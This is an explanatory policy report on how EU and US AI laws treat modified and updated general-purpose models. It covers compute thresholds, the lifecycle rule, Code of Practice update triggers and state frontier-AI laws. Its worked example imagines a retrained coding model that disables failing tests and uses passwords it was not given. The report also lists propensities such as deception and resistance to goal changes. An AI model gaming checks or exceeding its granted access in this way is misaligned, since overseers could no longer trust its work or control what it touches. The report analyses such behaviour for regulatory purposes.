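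The effect is most serious for the largest models. If the original took more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, a third of that compute exceeds 10^25, the Act's threshold for systemic risk. A company could use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to modify the model in the last row and, at 24%, remain below the criterion. If it had used the same amount to train its own model, it would have had to notify the Commission and assess the risks. The amount of compute available for dangerous changes below the criterion is therefore largest for the most capable models, where the draft's fixed limit would have been much stricter.

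The Commission expects few modifications to exceed the criterion at present, and calls it "primarily forward-looking". In the draft, it went further and assumed, without offering evidence, that no downstream modification at that time significantly changed systemic risk.

The July 2025 version of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still appears to be current. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) lists guidelines on general-purpose AI as published on 18 July 2026, but the year is probably an error for 2025. The official text and the Commission's page for it are both dated 18 July 2025, and 18 July 2026 was a Saturday. The AI Office has also released answers to frequently asked questions, some about models that another company has modified, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose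 AI models under AI Act*.

### When the original compute is unknown

If the original developer hasn't disclosed how much compute it used, the modifier should first try to estimate the amount. The European Commission substitutes a fixed value only if the modifier can't make an estimate. That value is 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk and 10^23 FLOP for other models, and the limit for the modification is a third of it.

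Some summaries present these fallback values as the general rule. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists a third of 10^23 FLOP for all general-purpose models and a third of 10^25 FLOP for those with systemic risk, but omits the condition that these values apply only when the original compute is unknown. A reader in the Madrid publisher's position would conclude that the limit was 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, when it was 63 times higher.

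The fallback values are normally stricter than the real limit because they assume that the original model only just reached the threshold for its class. So when a developer keeps its compute secret, companies that modify its model can become providers after much less training. If the Madrid publisher couldn't estimate the original model's compute, its limit would be about 80 billion tokens instead of 5 trillion. Modifiers therefore have a strong reason to estimate the compute and to favor high estimates.

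Anyone can see how many parameters an open model has, but not how many tokens the developer trained it on. If the publisher assumed 30 trillion tokens rather than 15 trillion, it would double its limit, but its estimate would still have to be within the Commission's 30% margin of error. Presumably a company that can't honestly claim this much accuracy has to use the fallback value, though the Commission doesn't say so.

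Even honest estimates can leave it unclear whether a modifier has crossed the compute threshold. Suppose a modifier reports that it used 30% of the original compute, and both of its estimates are off by the permitted 30%. If it underestimated its own compute and overestimated the original, the true share is 0.3 × 1.3 ÷ 0.7, or 56%. If the errors go the other way, the true share is 16%.

### Several firms in turn

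Developers often modify open models that others have already modified. For example, one developer releases a model, another adapts it to a language, and a third trains that version to write code. The guidelines have no rule for successive modifications. Suppose the first model took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and three firms then modify it in turn, each adding a quarter of the total compute of the version it receives.

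| Firm | Compute added | Total afterwards | Share of the version it received | Share of the first model | All additions so far, as a share of the first model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.5 × 10^24 | 7.5 × 10^24 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Second | 1.9 × 10^24 | 9.4 × 10^24 | 25% | 31% | 56% |
| Third | 2.3 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 25% | 39% | 95% |

The result depends on what "the original model" means. If it means the version each firm received, which seems the most natural reading, no firm exceeds the one-third threshold. If it means the first model in the chain, the third firm becomes a provider. If the Commission added up all the modifications, the second firm would already be a provider, perhaps without knowing how much compute the first firm had used.

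Together, the three developers have nearly doubled the compute that went into the model, but on the natural reading none of them has to document anything. The legal test doesn't help much if the Commission applies it to one firm at a time, because each change may be modest. To account for the combined change, the Commission would have to compare the last version with the first, then decide whether it was fair to hold the last firm responsible for the others' work. The same problem arises when one firm makes several modifications a few months apart, although adding those up would be much easier to justify.

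The third firm also takes the total compute above 10^25 FLOP. Under the draft, this alone would have made it the provider of a model with systemic risk, if it knew or could reasonably be expected to know the compute of the version it started from. The European Commission reasoned that a model below the threshold would not have had a systemic risk assessment, so somebody had to carry one out when the total crossed the threshold.

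The final guidelines do not include this rule in the section on modifiers, which covers only models that already had systemic risk before modification. Part of the rule remains in the annex, where the European Commission asks developers who start from existing parameters to count the compute that produced them toward their own total. If a firm adds 3 × 10^24 FLOP to a model trained with 8 × 10^24, it has added more than a third of the original compute and becomes the provider of a model with a total of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The Act's general presumption of systemic risk should then apply to that model.

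That leaves firms that cross 10^25 FLOP without adding more than a third of the original model's compute. If the original took B FLOP, such a firm can add at most B ÷ 3, for a total of 4B ÷ 3, which is above 10^25 only if B is more than 7.5 × 10^24. The gap therefore affects only originals between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, but a chain of modifications can move a model into that range, as the second firm's modification did here. The third firm's version would then meet the Act's presumption of systemic risk, but the firm would not be its provider under the one-third criterion.

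The draft rule had a drawback too, because it could have given a small company the full set of duties for barely changing a model. If the model was at 9.999 × 10^24 FLOP, a fine-tune of 2 × 10^21 FLOP would have been enough. The Commission doesn't explain why it left the rule out. It could have kept the rule for modifications above some minimum size, which would have covered the third firm without catching trivial changes.

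### What the new provider has to do

A modifier that becomes a provider usually has duties only for its own changes. Under Recital 109, it can comply by adding information about the modification, including new sources of training data, to the existing technical documentation. If the software company in the earlier example had exceeded the one-third threshold, it would have to document its reinforcement learning, apply a copyright policy to the data it used and publish a summary of that data. It wouldn't have to describe the 10 trillion tokens used to train the original model. If it were based outside the EU, it would also have to appoint an EU representative before releasing the model.

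These duties apply only if the modified model is still general-purpose, and it might no longer be after very narrow training. The duties also apply only if the company places the model on the EU market. Internal use counts as placing it on the market if the use is essential to a service for other people or affects people's rights.

If the software company released its version under a free and open-source licence, it would get the usual exemption from the documentation duties and wouldn't need a representative. But it doesn't inherit this exemption from the original model. An open licence normally allows others to turn a model into a closed commercial product, and a company that does so has to document its changes. It may have no existing documentation to add to, because the original developer was exempt from writing any.

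The modifier's duties are much heavier if the original model had systemic risk. The European Commission then presumes that the modified model has it too, and the modifier takes on all the duties of a provider of such a model. When it notifies the Commission, the modifier must estimate the compute to two significant figures and explain how it made the estimate.

The European Commission's draft required the new provider to carry out the risk assessment "anew", using whatever information was available about the original model, and did not limit the provider's duties to the modification. The final version omits these words, but the result is probably the same. The Commission expects such a modification to significantly change the systemic risk, and nobody can assess that change by looking only at the new training data. For example, a harmless-looking set of chemistry exercises might greatly increase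 the risk when combined with what the model had already learned.

The modifier may try to rebut the presumption by showing that its version no longer matches the most advanced models, for example because the training has made it good at one task and poor at most others. It can't rely on safeguards, because the European Commission regards them as a way to reduce systemic risk, not as evidence that the model poses none.

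A modifier's duties increase sharply at the threshold. A company that modifies a model with systemic risk using 32% of the original training compute has no duties as a provider of the modified version, while one that uses 34% may need to fully assess the safety of a model that someone else built. The original provider doesn't have to assess the 32% version either, because it is responsible only for the model it released and for what it could reasonably foresee.

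### Originals from before August 2025

Older models have a grace period until August 2027. The European Commission applies it to a model's whole lifecycle, including later development by the original provider. But it notes that "different considerations apply" when another company makes the changes, and doesn't say whether that company can use the grace period too.

Two law firms conclude that someone who modifies a model can't rely on the grace period for older models. Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission* treats a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute as the release of a new model, whose provider must comply immediately. In *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025), Clifford Chance observes that the Commission seems to have avoided calling the result a new model, but still thinks the rules apply to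 anyone who has significantly changed an older one since 2 August 2025. The firms' conclusion is the better reading because the grace period is for providers who had released a model before that date, and someone who modifies that model in 2026 becomes the provider of a version that wasn't yet on the market.

The modifier can therefore have to provide documentation before the original developer does. Suppose the software company had modified a model from 2024 and released its version in September 2026. It would already need to have documented its reinforcement learning, while the original developer would have almost another year to document the training on the first 10 trillion tokens. Until then, customers would have a detailed account of the reinforcement learning but possibly no account of the original training.

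### Staying below the line

A clear numerical limit gives companies an incentive to stay just below it. They can split the work between firms or over time, or choose an original model that took more compute to train. They can also improve the system around the model without any training, for instance by adding better tools. Companies will often have ordinary technical reasons for doing these things, so it's hard to tell whether they are trying to avoid the limit.

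Some methods also change a model a lot with little compute. Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, is one, because the compute behind the stronger model doesn't count. Developers can also merge models by averaging their parameters, which takes almost no training. The European Commission includes the compute behind every merged model in the total for systemic risk, but it's unclear whether any of it counts as compute "used for the modification".

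The legal test is whether the change to the model is significant, and compute is only an indication of that. The Commission can therefore treat a company as a provider even if its modification involved little training. But companies value the compute threshold because it is predictable, and each exception would make it less so. It would also be awkward to pursue a company that had relied on the threshold, since the FAQ says most fine-tuning stays outside the rules. To use the legal test in practice, the Commission would need to say in advance what other evidence it would consider, such as results on tests of dangerous capabilities.

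It would also need to find out about the change. The modifier does the calculation itself. The Commission expects providers to document their assumptions, but a company that concludes it has used less than a third doesn't consider itself a provider, so it has no obvious reason to keep such a record or show it to anyone. Companies that build systems on a model have a right to complain to the AI Office about its provider. They may be the first to notice that a modified version can do far more than the original, but they are unlikely to complain if they like the new abilities.

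## What does EU law ask of developers who update their own models?

When a developer updates its own general-purpose model, the European Commission regards the result as the same model, however much training the update took. The developer must still keep its documentation current and, if the model has systemic risk, continue to assess that risk. A voluntary code of practice specifies which changes call for a new assessment and in which cases the developer must finish it before release.

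### The lifecycle rule

Under the European Commission's final guidelines, a model's lifecycle starts with the large pre-training run and includes everything the provider, or someone acting on its behalf, later does to the model, before or after release. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the draft and final guidelines, describes the result of a provider's own later work as "never a new model". A developer could use twice as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pre-training and still have the same model. The one-third criterion applies only to other companies.

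The Commission interprets "model" broadly because developers merge models, compress them and train them on each other's outputs, which makes it hard to say where one model ends and the next begins. If a company sells three versions from one pre-training run under three names, they are legally one model.

Clifford Chance also identifies the large pre-training run as the central concept, but such a run can be hard to recognise. If a developer trained last year's model on 10 trillion tokens of new general text, this might count as either further development or a second large pre-training run, and the Commission doesn't explain how to tell which. Distillation raises a similar problem, because a small model that learns from a large model's answers may have had its own pre-training run, yet the Commission lists distillation among the techniques that make models hard to separate.

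### The compute limits in the April 2025 draft

The European Commission's draft distinguished between "distinct models" and "model versions". A developer produced a distinct model if it did a second large pre-training run, or if it modified its own model using more than about 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP. A modification above that threshold required separate documentation and a separate summary of the training content. For the systemic-risk duties, a modification produced a distinct model if it significantly changed the systemic risk, which the Commission presumed above about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Anything else was a version. An update between the two thresholds could therefore count as a new model for documentation but not for risk assessment.

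The lower limit would have applied to many routine updates. For the model in the Madrid publisher's example, it was about 0.05% of the original training text. Removing it saved developers from writing near-identical documents for successive updates.

The higher limit would have been more useful. A developer would have known in advance that an update of that size needed its own risk assessment, and the AI Office could have checked the compute without knowing how the model behaved. Under the final guidelines, no amount of compute triggers a separate assessment for a developer's own update. The change also extends the grace period for older models to every later update by the original provider. Under the draft, a large update in 2026 would presumably have counted as a distinct model and had no grace period.

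But a single lifecycle makes it harder for a developer to argue that an update is too small to matter. The draft said only that a new version "may warrant" another risk assessment, whereas the final guidelines make the assessment continuous.

### Duties that continue after release

A law can impose duties when a developer updates a model even if it treats the result as the same model, as California does for substantially modified models. In the EU, the provider of any general-purpose model must apply its copyright policy to new training data and update the public summary of training content in the circumstances the AI Office specifies. It must also keep its technical documentation up to date, unless the open-source exemption applies.

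These duties don't require safety tests. If retraining made a model without systemic risk much more likely to deceive users, its developer would have to document the new training and the results of any evaluations it had run, but the rules for models would not require it to test for deception.

An update can also move a model into the systemic-risk category. The European Commission tells developers below the 10^25 FLOP threshold to keep monitoring their compute throughout the model's lifecycle, because later training adds to the total. If a developer had used 7 × 10^24 FLOP and planned another 4 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.1 × 10^25. The developer might have to notify the Commission before finishing the training, since the two-week deadline starts when it can foresee crossing the threshold. If a developer has persuaded the Commission that its model, though above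 the threshold, doesn't match the most advanced ones, it must notify the Commission again when an update substantially changes the facts behind that decision.

Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk throughout the model's lifecycle. The Commission suggests combining ongoing measures with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions. It leaves the details to the code of practice.

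### What triggers an updated Model Report

Those details are in the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Independent experts drafted the chapter, and companies can sign the Code to show that they comply with the Act. The chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. The chairs expected it to concern about 5 to 15 providers, according to their statement at the start of *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's web edition of the text.

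A company that has signed must write a Model Report before it releases a model. The report justifies the company's view that the systemic risks are acceptable, and lists foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Under Measure 7.6, the company must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification "has been materially undermined". The Code gives these examples:

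- One of the listed conditions has come about.
- The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed materially or will do so, for example because of further training, new tools or more computing power for each answer.
- People are using the model, or building it into systems, in materially different ways.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
- New findings or better test methods suggest that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate.

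A model's capabilities are what it can do, its propensities are what it tends to do, and its affordances are what its setting allows it to do, such as using a payment system. A company could therefore need a new report after connecting an unchanged model to new tools, or after another company's similar model caused an accident.

The word "propensities" matters most for alignment. The Code's examples include misalignment with human intent, acting without regard for the law, harmful resistance to having goals changed, and colluding with other AI models. A company may therefore have to reassess a model that behaves worse, even if it has become no more capable.

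Propensities matter less when the company decides whether a risk is acceptable. For the main risks, such as chemical weapons or loss of control, it must define risk tiers in terms of capabilities and may add propensities. A company could report that its model had become more deceptive and conclude that the model was still in the same tier. The company would have to take the finding into account, but the Code doesn't say how much weight to give it.

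The Code lists weaker safeguards as a reason to review a company's Safety and Security Framework, the document that describes how it manages risk across its models. They are not among the Code's examples of when to update a Model Report, but they can still trigger a new one under the general rule. For example, if a company had justified a release by pointing to a filter that blocks questions about nerve agents, removing the filter would undermine that justification.

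### How quickly the company must act

| Situation | Time limit |
|---|---|
| A deliberate change requires an update and the company will release it | Full assessment and updated report before release |
| Something else requires an update, such as an incident | A reasonable time after the company becomes aware of it |
| The model is among the company's most capable on the market | An updated report at least every six months |
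| The company has approved an updated report | Access for the AI Office within five business days |

The full assessment has four steps. The company identifies the risks, analyses them, decides whether they are acceptable and, if they aren't, adds safeguards and starts again. It can reuse earlier work that is still appropriate, but under the Code, an appropriate period for evaluators to run most tests is at least 20 business days. A developer that changes its model every week can't repeat this each time, so the system works only if most weekly changes are not material. Between full assessments, the company runs lighter tests, which can be automated.

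The six-month rule helps with changes that are small individually but add up. It resembles the periodic check that CERRE suggested for high-risk systems. The company can skip the report if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed since the last report, or if it will release a more capable model in less than a month. The rule also stops applying to an older model once it is no longer among the company's most capable, even if millions of people still use it and the company keeps retraining it.

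The AI Office doesn't approve updates in advance. Since the five days run from the company's approval of the report, the new version may already be public when officials first read about it. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can take up to 15 more business days to send the report, but it must send an interim version without delay, including its reasons for going ahead.

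### Models that are "similarly safe or safer"

The Code relaxes some duties when a company can compare a model with a "safe reference model". The reference model must have completed the full assessment, or have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025. The company must also know enough about the reference model's design, behaviour and safeguards, and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

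The model under comparison then has to meet three conditions for each risk:

- The company foresees no materially different way in which the risk could lead to harm.
- The model scores no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
- The company knows of no difference, including in propensities or safeguards, that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk.

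If the model qualifies, the company doesn't have to bring in independent evaluators for that risk. If it qualifies for every identified risk, the company also doesn't have to update its Model Report every six months. The company must still explain in the report why the comparison is valid. If the reference later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

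*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, illustrates the idea with a developer that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. After showing that Opus is safe, the developer could rely on that work for Sonnet if it applied similar safeguards. This is reasonable for risks that depend on ability, since a weaker model is unlikely to give better help with a weapon than a stronger one. It is less reasonable for risks that depend on propensities. A smaller model can be worse at chemistry but more inclined to ignore instructions, and lightweight benchmarks of ability wouldn't reveal that inclination. The third condition covers this difference only if the developer knows about it, although the Code also calls for a safety margin to allow for missing information.

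### A large round of reinforcement learning

Suppose a company that has signed the Code trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and releases it after a full assessment. Four months later, it uses another 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train the model further, with reinforcement learning on long programming projects. The new version finishes more projects, but it also disables a failing test or uses a password it wasn't given in 6% of projects, up from 1%. Its chemistry and biology scores stay the same.

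| Source of the duty | What it means for the company |
|---|---|
| Lifecycle rule | The new version is the same model, although the extra training took 40% of the original compute. The company updates its documentation, applies its copyright policy to the new data, updates the training summary if necessary and continues to assess the risk. |
| Code, before release | Further training has materially changed the model's propensities, so the company carries out a full assessment, including of loss of control. It seeks independent evaluators, decides whether the risks are acceptable and completes an updated Model Report with a list of changes. |
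| Code, after approval of the report | The company gives the AI Office access within five business days. After release, it monitors how the new version behaves. |

The company can't use the "similarly safe" route for loss of control, because it knows about the change in behaviour. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards and assess the model again before going ahead. Under the April 2025 draft, the company would also have had a distinct model, since the training took more than three times the higher limit.

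If the company had measured only how many projects the model finished, and that number had stayed the same while the model's methods became worse, it might have seen no reason to update the report. The company must finish the assessment before release only if a change triggers an update, and it decides for itself whether one does, often from its lighter tests. It would also have more time if it used the new version only internally, for example to write its own software. The deadline would then be a "reasonable" time, although the Code still forbids the company to use a model whose risks it hasn't found acceptable.

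### Trigger points in companies' own frameworks

The Code lets each company decide when to run the lighter tests, but the company must describe and justify its trigger points in its framework. These can depend on time, training compute, the stage of development, who has access, the compute used to generate answers, or affordances. The Code doesn't set a value for any of them, so one company could test every month and another after every 10^24 FLOP.

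Some early company frameworks required new tests whenever "effective compute" (training compute adjusted for better methods) grew by a fixed multiple. A company that has signed the Code can still use such a trigger for its lighter tests, but it can't rely on the trigger alone, because a change in behaviour can require a full assessment even if it took little compute. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, offers a template framework based mainly on the Code (METR, 2025). Companies may copy the template, but METR doesn't present it as ideal.

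Companies write their own trigger points, so they can change them. A company must record why it changed its framework and give the AI Office the new version within five business days. It must review the framework at least once a year. Officials can therefore see when a company has made its testing less frequent, but the Code doesn't set a minimum frequency for the lighter tests.

### What depends on the developer

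For models that change every week, continuous duties make more sense than a rule that applies only when there is a new model. The Code's test could cover a short round of training that made a model deceptive, which a compute threshold would miss. The weakness is that the developer must look for the change, recognise it as material and report it, even if that might delay its own product.

The Code includes some safeguards against this. Companies must collect information about a model's behaviour after release and normally give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version. An outside evaluator who tested the programming model might well notice the disabled tests, but the public would already be using the model by then. The Code also recommends that the executive who monitors risk not be in charge of research or products. The European Commission's study *Risk responsibility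 allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) finds that, of the Code's rules on responsibility, this division of responsibilities most needs clarification.

Companies that haven't signed the Code are not bound by its update triggers, six-month rule or deadlines. The Act still requires them to assess systemic risk throughout a model's lifecycle, and they must report to the AI Office how they do so. The European Commission suggests that they compare their own measures with those in a code it has found adequate and explain any gaps. It also warns that they may receive more requests for information, including about changes to their models. The AI Office may not learn of an update to one of these models unless it asks.

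## How do American AI laws treat modified models?

California, New York and Illinois require developers of the most capable AI models to publish a report when they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one, but none of these states defines that phrase. The laws are also unclear about companies that modify someone else's model. On the most natural reading, nobody has to report on most of the resulting versions. An earlier Californian bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have made the original developer responsible for those versions. Colorado regulates automated decisions about people, and how it treats a modified system depends mainly on whether the change alters the system's purpose.

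### Does later training count towards the threshold?

The laws in California, New York and Illinois apply to models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* traces that number to Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order required developers of models above the threshold to report to the federal government, but did not specify whether fine-tuning counted. A developer that used 9 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning could have argued that its model was below the threshold because only pre-training counted.

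California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, defines a "frontier model" by the total computing power used to train it, and explicitly includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws). The same model, at 1.1 × 10^26 operations, would therefore be a frontier model in California, and an update alone can take a model over the threshold.

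The threshold still excludes many models that the EU covers. The programming model that disabled failing tests more often after further training took a total of 4.2 × 10^25 operations to train. The EU's Code of Practice would have required its developer to reassess it, but SB 53 would have imposed no duties on the developer, however badly the new version behaved.

### What does "substantially modified" mean?

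Under SB 53, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report includes the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions. Developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved.

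A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a weapon such as a biological one, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

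The law doesn't define "substantially modified." Instead, large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, in which they explain how they decide that a model has changed enough to need a new report. Smaller frontier developers have to publish the basic report, but they don't have to explain how they decide when one is due.

Companies could choose very different criteria, such as promising a new report after every large pre-training run or whenever their tests show a material change in risk. Suppose a company with the pre-training criterion takes a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations and adds 1.2 × 10^26 operations of reinforcement learning, which makes the model much more likely to use passwords it wasn't given. The company's framework wouldn't require a new report. The state could still argue that the modification was substantial, because the law itself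 imposes the duty to report. But the state would have no statutory definition to rely on.

Even if the company published a report, it might contain no new safety tests. SB 53 requires a summary of the risk assessments the company carried out under its framework, but doesn't separately require a new assessment of every modified version. The EU's Code is stricter because it calls for a full assessment before a materially changed model is released.

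One advantage of California's approach is that a company can write a criterion that covers changes in behaviour, and the public can compare it with what other companies promise. But a company that writes a broad criterion gives itself more work and more ways to break the law. If it later narrows the criterion, it has to publish the new framework and its reasons within 30 days.

The duty to report also depends on deployment, which means making the model available to a third party for purposes other than developing or evaluating it. A developer that uses a modified model only to write its own software doesn't need a transparency report. Large developers must still send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

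California may not define "substantially modified" for some time. From 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the terms "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but "substantially modified" isn't on the list. Another Californian law uses similar wording. According to the bill summary on CalMatters, it requires developers of generative AI systems to post documentation about their training data before they release a system or a "substantial modification" to one.

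### Who answers for someone else's version?

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold of 10^26 operations. The definition is hard to apply to a company that starts from another company's model, such as one that downloads an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and adds 4 × 10^25 of its own.

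If only the company's own compute counts, the company is well below the threshold and has no duties. If the original training run also counts, the total is 2.4 × 10^26 operations and the company is a frontier developer. But under this second reading, a student who fine-tuned the same model for an afternoon would also be a frontier developer. That would be hard to reconcile with the legislature's stated aim of sparing smaller companies behind the frontier, so the first reading is more convincing.

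New York uses the same definition. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) concludes that companies aren't frontier developers if they only use, deploy, license, host or build applications on other companies' models. That list doesn't include retraining, so it doesn't fully settle whether a company that retrains another company's model is a frontier developer.

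On the narrower reading, neither company has to publish a transparency report for the modified version. The original developer reported on the model it released and hasn't deployed the modified one. A frontier model could also have no frontier developer. If one company used 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another added 6 × 10^25, the total of 1.4 × 10^26 would exceed the 10^26 threshold, but neither company would have exceeded it alone.

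### The answer in the vetoed bill

California's 2024 bill SB 1047, as recorded in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, applied to "covered models", which took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Fine-tuning one of these with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, produced a covered model in its own right.

Under SB 1047, a model fine-tuned with less compute than the bill's threshold was a "covered model derivative". Pillsbury, a law firm, explains that this category also included exact copies, copies with other changes after training, and copies combined with other software. Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* likewise describes the threshold as the amount of compute a fine-tuned model needed "to become non-derivative".

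Under the bill, the original developer remained responsible for derivatives. The July 2024 version prohibited making a covered model or a derivative available for commercial or public use if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or enable critical harm (Foley & Lardner, 2024). A later version required developers to take reasonable care. According to Mowshowitz, the attorney general could seek fines if a developer failed to do so and thereby caused or materially enabled critical harm, including harm from a derivative.

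The fine-tuning threshold was 30% of the bill's main threshold, close to the EU's one-third criterion. But it was a fixed amount of compute, like the limits in the European Commission's April 2025 draft. If the original model took 5 × 10^26 operations to train, a modifier would have become responsible after using 6% of that amount.

The bigger difference is that no provider is responsible for small modifications under the EU criterion, whereas SB 1047 would have made the original developer responsible for them. Before publishing a model's parameters, that developer would have had to consider whether someone else could cheaply remove the model's safeguards.

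This would have been a heavy burden for developers of open models, who can't supervise or recall every altered copy. A duty of reasonable care is less severe than liability for everything a stranger does with the model, but it could still have discouraged some releases. The rule made most sense for dangers the developer could foresee and test for before release, and less sense when a modifier deliberately taught the model something dangerous from private data.

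The cost floor could also have shifted more responsibility to original developers over time. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, meeting the compute threshold of 3 × 10^25 would cost $30 million, which is above the $10 million floor. If prices fell by 90%, 9 × 10^25 operations would cost $9 million. A company could then use that much compute, three times the threshold, to modify a covered model, and the result would still be a derivative. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute thresholds, but not the dollar amounts.

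Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and convened a working group on frontier model policy, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). SB 53, a later bill by the same senator, has no category for derivative models.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended law takes effect in January 2027. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) follows California's law almost word for word on modified models, including the duty to report and the lack of a definition.

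The most useful difference is that a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can adopt rules to implement the law. It could presumably use this power to define "substantially modified" or to require more information about updates. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one, so large developers would have some financial reason to follow a definition.

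New York may also receive information about other companies' versions after an incident. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the governor's approval memo, which allows a developer to describe the limits of its knowledge when it reports an incident involving a model that "an unaffiliated third party" has modified. This suggests the original developer may have to report a serious incident involving an altered copy, even though it never had to report on the copy's release. The amendments don't repeat this wording, but they let a large developer argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

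Illinois's governor signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The act contains the same compute clause and trigger for a transparency report. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* confirms that the act doesn't define "substantial" either.

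From 2028, however, large developers in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they complied with their framework and reporting duties. The auditor gets access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, so it could compare a company's criterion for substantial modification with the updates the company released that year. This would help if a company ignored its own criterion, but much less if the criterion was too narrow.

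The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on 19 May, said that the original developer would not be the frontier developer of a version made by an unaffiliated person. That person would be the frontier developer only if they met the definition for the modified version. The enacted law contains neither provision. The rule would have protected original developers, but still nobody would have had to report on small derivatives.

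A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly uses a test based on effects. A developer would not have to publish a safety protocol or a transparency report for a model if it doesn't reasonably foresee any material difference in capabilities or risks of critical harm from a model it has already evaluated. The test resembles the EU Code's "similarly safe" route, and the developer would judge what was foreseeable.

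### Colorado's shift from risk to use

Colorado's law is closer to the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, because it covers systems based on their use and has no compute threshold. The state's original AI act (Colorado General Assembly, 2024) defined an "intentional and substantial modification" as a deliberate change that created any new reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination.

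Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for the Colorado AI Act on 14 May 2026. It takes effect in January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The new law covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and insurance. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) keeps the old law's phrase "intentional and substantial modification" but redefines it as a deliberate change that materially alters a system's intended, documented, advertised, configured or contracted use.

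Suppose the Lyon firm sells its CV sorter in Colorado and retrains it on another year of applications, in a way that could foreseeably make it reject older applicants more often. This could have been an intentional and substantial modification under the 2024 definition, but it isn't under the new one because the tool still sorts CVs.

The retraining would probably be a "material update" instead, which is a change, including a change to model parameters, that the developer knows or should know is likely to materially affect relevant outputs or performance. The firm would have to notify employers within a reasonable time if they use the tool, and keep records such as version numbers and changelogs for at least three years. These duties don't include testing the new version for discrimination. They would at least help an employer work out when the rankings had changed, and a rejected applicant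 could ask which version had assessed them.

A company that modifies a general tool so that it starts to influence such decisions becomes a developer and must document the tool's uses and limits for customers. If an unaffiliated company changes the tool's use, the previous developer no longer counts as a developer. As in the EU, responsibility can therefore pass to the modifier even if it does not train the model.

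Sometimes nobody takes on the developer's duties for a modified model. Suppose a bank buys the CV sorter and retrains it to score its own loan applicants. The Lyon firm isn't the developer of the altered tool, because the bank has changed its use. The bank probably isn't either, because it doesn't supply the tool to anyone else and the tool was already covered before the change. The bank must still tell applicants about the tool, explain unfavourable decisions and offer human review where commercially reasonable. But if neither is the developer, nobody has to document how well a model built for CVs assesses borrowers.

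The federal order and the five state measures compare as follows:

| Measure | Who is caught | What counts as a change | What follows | What decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | No rule | Reports to the federal government | Compute, with fine-tuning left open |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | The fine-tuner above both thresholds, otherwise the original developer | Fine-tuning with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, costing over $10 million | A new covered model; smaller derivatives stay with the original developer | Compute and cost |
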